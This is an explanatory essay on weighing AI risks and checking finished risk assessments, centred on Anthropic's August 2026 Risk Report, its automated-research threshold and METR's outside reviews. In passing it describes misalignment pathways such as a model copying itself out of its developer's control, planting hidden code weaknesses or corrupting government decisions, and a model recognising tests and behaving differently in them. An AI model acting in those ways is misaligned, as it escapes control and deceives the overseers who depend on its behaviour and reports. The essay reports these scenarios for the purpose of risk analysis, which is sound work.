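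Defenders of the rule can answer that they count probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence supports a range of estimates and none is uniquely correct, the share of estimates that favour an option isn't the probability of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this is, partly because advocates of RDM often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The answer also doesn't work when analysts count futures, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen.

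The second question is why an analyst should settle for a good-enough option instead of choosing the one that is best under the largest number of estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad take a possible reason from voting theory. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the mixture, each may get 30 per cent, and the tax wins with 40. If people can vote for every policy they find acceptable, supporters of the mixture can vote for both versions and avoid splitting their vote. Robust satisficing resembles this second system, with probability estimates in place of voters, so its result depends less on how finely the analyst has divided up the options.

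It keeps this advantage only if the standard is fixed. RDM analysts usually define "good enough" by regret, which changes when somebody adds an option. Minimax regret has the same weakness. If rivals carry on, the rule picks safeguards. But there might also be a second safety method that costs the same, can't be combined with the first, and works in exactly the dangerous state where the first fails. The greatest regret from either method would then be 198, compared with 107.9 for a halt, so the rule would switch from safeguards to the halt because of an option that the government doesn't choose.

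Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think consistency matters more, and that an unavoidable catastrophe still counts as a catastrophe. A fixed standard also helps the government in the example because officials can publish it in advance. But Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting systems might do as well without a standard for what counts as good enough, so they leave the second question open.

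A satisficing rule can also permit a dominated option, since a policy may be good enough even when another is better in every future. Analysts can easily avoid this by removing dominated options first and then using the standard to narrow down the rest.

### What better information is worth

The government may be able to learn more before choosing. If it knew which state was true, it would pick the best option for that state every time, and its expected result would be

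0.01 × 17.9 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.48 × 20 + 0.50 × 2 = 10.78

Without that knowledge, the best it can expect is 7.82, by choosing safeguards. Perfect information is therefore worth about 2.96 years of consumption per person, nearly 30 times the cost of the safeguards.

Real research answers narrower questions, and some are worth much more than others:

| What the government learns | Value |
|---|---|
| **Whether AI would be dangerous** | 2.78 |
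| **Whether AI would be dangerous in a way that defeats the safeguards** | 1.80 |
| **Whether AI will be powerful or have only a modest impact** | 0.15 |

Learning about AI's impact is worth little. If AI turns out to be powerful, safeguards remain the best choice, and if it doesn't, the government saves only 0.3 by dropping them. On these numbers, a research budget should go mostly to finding out whether AI is dangerous, even though whether AI is overhyped is widely debated.

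Research on safety methods can also reduce the losses from precaution. In Gan's model of a limit on monthly risk, the regulator has to prepare for the least productive safety research that it can't rule out. If it had evidence that research matched the model's central estimate of productivity, customers could lose as little as 4.1 per cent of the value of five years of AI services under a comparable policy, instead of 13 per cent.

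American guidance on regulation, which Sunstein's essay quotes, lets agencies defer a decision while they collect data but warns that delay is costly. Suppose the government halts development for a year to run a test, and the delay removes a tenth of AI's later benefits. If the test always detects dangerous AI, the expected result is 9.54, compared with 7.82 for requiring safeguards at once. If it detects only half of the dangerous cases and never raises a false alarm, the expected result is 7.74, slightly worse than requiring safeguards at once. The government could also run the test while developers continue under safeguards, which avoids the delay but leaves people exposed to any catastrophe that happens before the results arrive.

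## Checking a finished assessment

The government in the example is more likely to receive a finished assessment from a company, an agency or a consultant than to carry out these steps itself. It then has to decide how far to rely on the assessment. It can learn a lot without redoing the work, because signs of most mistakes can be spotted in the written assessment.

### Eight checks

Careful arithmetic can't rescue an assessment of the wrong decision, so a reader should look at the decision first and the numbers later.

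1. **Decision and baseline.** The assessor should say who is choosing, between which options, over what period and compared with what. If this is missing, the summary calls AI "dangerous" or "beneficial" and never names the alternative.
2. **All three kinds of outcome.** Harm, benefit and an impact much smaller than forecast each need an estimate. One sign of failure is forty pages on catastrophe and a paragraph on medicine, or the reverse. Another is a set of scenarios in which AI always becomes powerful.
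3. **Traceable pathways.** A reader should be able to pick the worst outcome in the summary and follow it back, step by step, to a hazard. In a bad assessment the trail soon ends in a phrase such as "could lead to", with no evidence behind it.
4. **Ranges.** Warning signs include a single precise figure and an adjective that the assessor hasn't defined. "Less than" and "up to" also deserve suspicion, because they give one end of a range and leave out the other.
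5. **Dependence.** The assessor multiplies probabilities, or lists several safeguards, without asking what could defeat them all at once.
6. **Controllable factors.** If the probability of catastrophe is the same under every option, the assessor has probably treated a choice as fixed. If the plan has no fallback, the assessor has probably treated its success as a choice.
7. **Changed inputs.** The assessor should say how far each important number would have to move before the recommendation changed. A weak assessment has one table of results, or varies only the inputs that hardly matter.
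8. **Conditions for revision.** A good assessment names an observation, a threshold and what will happen when someone crosses it. A promise to "continue to monitor developments" names none of them.

An assessment that fails the first or third check should usually go back to its author. A reader can often repair the other failures. For example, if an assessor puts the danger at 2 per cent and gives no range, the government can still work out that safeguards are the best option on average when the danger is between 1.2 and 9.9 per cent. It then only needs to ask the assessor whether the true figure could be outside that range.

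### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an unusually good test because an outside evaluator read the private version and described how it differed from the public one. The report came out on 14 August and covers the company's models up to 15 July, including one called Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (roughly, models that act in ways their makers would reject) as low, up from very low in February. It also rated the risk from automated research, in which AI takes over improving AI, as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company was less confident in the second rating than before because its models had nearly mastered the best tests of research tasks.

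Anthropic handled the baseline fairly well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises it for estimating both the total risk from its models and the extra risk they add given that other developers exist. But these estimates rate a situation and don't compare options. The government in the example could use them in its decision, but it would still have to work out what each policy would change.

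The coverage of outcomes is narrower because the ratings concern catastrophic harm, so smaller harms and missed benefits don't affect them. Anthropic did include a separate section on the benefits of its operating as a leading AI company, but those are different from the benefits of AI, and a company is not a neutral judge of its own usefulness.

The pathways are the strongest part of Anthropic's assessment. For misalignment, it lists eight, such as a model that copies itself out of the company's control, one that plants hidden weaknesses in code to help a later model, and one that corrupts decisions within a major government. It then argues through eight numbered claims, many of them subdivided, so a critic can say exactly which one is doubtful. In a long critique, Mowshowitz rejects the claim that the list of threats is sufficient. He thinks it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core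 threats, and he objects that the misalignment section covers only intended harm. It excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, which can also do serious damage.

Anthropic also acknowledged that many of its later claims depend on its first, which is that the models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving in secret. Those later claims assume that someone would notice a misbehaving model, so they fail if the first claim is false. The eight claims are therefore not eight separate layers of protection. Mowshowitz points out that the evidence for the first claim comes mostly from tests, and a model with strong hidden abilities might recognise a test and behave differently in it.

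### A range cut down to one number

The report did worst on ranges. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold, which the company reaches if AI roughly doubles the pace at which its models improve. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had accelerated progress "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

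In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and concluded that the public version had understated the pace. "Less than two" and "roughly two" are both true of 1.97, but only "roughly two" makes clear that the threshold is close.

The seventh check, asking how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the conclusion, would have exposed the problem. An error of about 1.5 per cent in that indicator would have put Anthropic over the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. On that indicator alone, "not crossed" was about as likely to be wrong as right.

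The overall rating held up much better. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, even though it thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not crossed it. The understatement therefore deprived outsiders of the early warning that such a threshold is meant to give, but it did not hide a catastrophe.

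### What Anthropic showed and what it withheld

METR's staff had far better access than the public and saw forecasts of a future model's results. But they didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

The public saw the conclusions and a minority of the best evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The items it had to leave out included the two that bear most directly on what happens next: the forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis of what might slow progress down.

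Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since spreading such methods could increase the danger being assessed. But a company could use the same argument to hide almost anything inconvenient, and an outsider couldn't tell whether it was doing so. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

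### How the threshold came to be met

Anthropic changed its position within three months of the report. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces the later steps through the documents the company filed before going public.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **14 August** | Risk report | The acceleration is below a factor of two |
| **26 October** | Share prospectus | Anthropic may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
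| **2 November** | First amendment | This has already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| **5 November** | METR's review | The models of 15 July may already have crossed it |
| **9 November** | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| **10 November** | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

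The last two entries can be consistent, even though they seem to conflict, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole course. The policy defines a doubling as two years' normal progress in one year, which Anthropic may either "observe or expect". AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration.

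Counting expectations is sensible because benchmark scores reflect research that has already taken place, so a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Cotra read the public evidence as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

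The dates don't show whether METR changed Anthropic's mind. The word "imminently" appeared three days before METR published, but METR had already been working with the company since August.

The baseline is also uncertain. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. As an invented example, if models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast, but if 12 is a fairer figure for the earlier period, it is only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's policy deals with this partly by requiring a comparison with both the fastest extended progress the company achieved without significant help from AI and the progress it would have expected without that help.

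The eighth check also covers what follows when a company meets its threshold. Anthropic's policy describes plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for threats from staff and AI systems, and do more security research. Yet in the filing that announced the determination, the company was still "evaluating the implications". The company also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. The list shows what the company regards as outside its control, though a reader may suspect that some of the measures are within its control but expensive.

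Companies can also change their thresholds. The August report has a section on new wording for two of them, including the one for automated research. Mowshowitz expects any leading laboratory that crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to rewrite it or find some other way around it. Companies sometimes have good reasons to improve a definition, so a change doesn't prove evasion by itself. But a reader who sees "not crossed" should check whether the answer would have been the same under the previous wording.

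### A fact that no reader could have checked

The report also corrects the previous one. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters failed to run on one group of conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its February report, and it later revised that report's verdict for the worse.

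A careful reader in February could have applied all eight checks and found nothing wrong. The checks test whether the conclusions follow from the stated facts, so someone had to inspect the filters to find out whether they were running.

### What current rules ask for

The four sets of rules that a government is most likely to find cited in an assessment of AI differ on whether benefits count. All four leave much of the decision about acceptable risk to the organisation doing the assessment.

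| Rules | Status | Do benefits count? | Who sets the acceptable level of risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety chapter of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI** | Published in July 2025; voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with binding law | It doesn't ask for an estimate of them | The developer, which must justify its choice to the EU's AI Office |
| **NIST AI Risk Management Framework** | First version published in January 2023; voluntary | Yes, organisations should document them | The organisation, within any limits set by law |
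| **ISO/IEC 23894** | Published in 2023; guidance | Yes, because it follows ISO 31000 | The organisation |
| **ISO/IEC 42005** | Published in 2025; guidance | Yes, alongside harms | The organisation |

The European code is the most demanding. It applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers define levels of risk in advance, say which are acceptable and leave a margin for error. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The AI Act, the law behind the code, set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers for breaching their duties.

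The American framework is broader and looser. It covers all kinds of AI and organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It explicitly does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. In July 2025 the White House called for a revision to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, so readers should check which version an assessor used.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general steps of ISO 31000 to an organisation's AI, while ISO/IEC 42005 describes how to assess a particular system's effects on individuals, groups and society. An assessor who follows only ISO/IEC 23894 can limit the assessment to the organisation's own objectives and leave out effects on people outside it.

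None of the four sets the kind of numerical limit on catastrophic risk that some researchers have proposed. A reader who is told that an assessment complies with one of them therefore learns something about how the assessor worked, but very little about whether the risk is acceptable. The reader still has to find the level of risk that the organisation chose and ask who agreed to it.

### The gaps in the methods

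Some failures come from the state of the field, and no assessor could have avoided them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature for unresolved problems at each stage, from planning to reducing the risk, and sorts them into three kinds: those where scientists don't agree on the answer, those where new AI practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it properly.

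Anthropic's report offers a plausible example of each. Researchers who have seen the same internal data disagree about how much AI is speeding up research, which is a lack of consensus. Revising a threshold between reports fits poorly with established risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria before it analyses a risk. Having the filters off was a failure of practice, since nobody disputed that they should have been on.

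Readers can use this distinction to decide what to ask for. More research might settle the first kind of problem. The second needs a decision by regulators or standards bodies. The third, such as a company forgetting to switch on a filter, needs an inspection rather than more research.

Most AI standards also predate general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues explain that planning normally begins with the system's intended use, its likely users and the conditions in which it will operate. A maker of insulin pumps can describe these in a page, but a developer can't do the same for a model that people use for homework, legal advice and hacking. An assessor of such a model who copies the standard's headings may fill them with generalities.

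The difficulties continue through the later stages, which include gathering information inside and outside the company, estimating likelihood and severity, and deciding what risk to accept and whether to release a model. Ziosi and colleagues don't propose solutions, though they say which organisations are best placed to find them. They also warn that a short list of problems in an area may only mean that researchers haven't explored it enough to say what is wrong with it. To keep its scope manageable, their review leaves out monitoring, record-keeping and communication, which are the activities that would reveal a filter that isn't running.

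### Assessors who gain from the result

A company that assesses its own model usually gains from a verdict of low risk. A reader should therefore give that verdict less weight, though it may still be true.

Suppose a reader thinks beforehand that a model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A neutral assessor would report "low risk" for 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones. The developer, which tends to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour, would report it for 99 per cent of safe models and 70 per cent of dangerous ones. After a favourable verdict, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that the model is safe:

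- from the neutral assessor: 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.04) = 95 per cent
- from the developer: 0.792 / (0.792 + 0.14) = 85 per cent

An unfavourable verdict, however, is stronger evidence when it comes from the developer, because people rarely admit something against their interest without good reason. If the developer reports that the risk is not low, the chance that the model is dangerous is 88 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if the neutral assessor reports it.

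It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's admission that it had met the threshold went against its interest. The admission invites regulation. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, and as implying that the company would lose to its rivals without it. Investors who believe this may welcome news of faster research. A company selling shares can also be sued for misleading statements, which gives it a separate reason to disclose. The admission is still informative, though probably less so than if it had clearly gone against Anthropic's interest.

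Other assessors have interests too. A consultant may want the next contract, and a campaign group may raise more money from a frightening result than from a dull one. Anthropic's report includes an unusual review of its misalignment assessment, by the company's own AI model, Claude. Claude raised a real concern, that the company may shape its models to do well on the measures it later uses to judge them, but a reader shouldn't count a review by one of the systems under assessment as independent.

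### What outside review adds and costs

METR's record with Anthropic is good evidence that outside review finds problems. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this, and METR (2026) said in an update that it expected Anthropic to change the public text. In November, METR described the gap between the private and public versions of the August report, which nobody could have found from the public version alone.

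The terms of a review matter as much as whether one took place. METR's review of the research section drew on extensive internal data, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had cut anything and whether its findings depended on what was missing. A second METR review of the same report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much lighter. It drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no cuts and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but a veto can influence what people write even if nobody uses it. The phrase "reviewed by METR" would describe both reviews equally well.

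A reader of any outside review should check who paid for it, what the reviewers saw, who could cut the text, and whether the reviewers could say where it was cut. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the larger assessment but received free use of Anthropic's models, which is a modest benefit. A bigger pressure is that METR can't do this kind of work without access, which the company may refuse next time. External review was also still optional in August. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could request an external review of the report but hadn't done so.

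The larger assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's work. That costs little compared with training a leading model, but few people have the skills to do it, and every company would need them at the same time.

Delay is a bigger problem. METR's review appeared sixteen weeks after the cutoff date of Anthropic's assessment of its models. If research was moving at about twice its old pace, the company made roughly as much progress in those weeks as it would previously have made in seven months. Evaluators who work inside a company all year could shorten the gap, but they might also come to share its views.

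Review can also create false confidence. A government may stop reading a report after learning that experts checked it, even if they checked only one of several sections. Each additional person who sees the internal data could also leak a method that helps a less careful developer.

Showing the full evidence to a public body that is bound to keep it confidential can reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to obtain the complete METR assessment. A regulator with the power to demand the evidence wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill for access. It would still need people who could interpret the evidence, since much of what was withheld had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained unsure what it showed overall.
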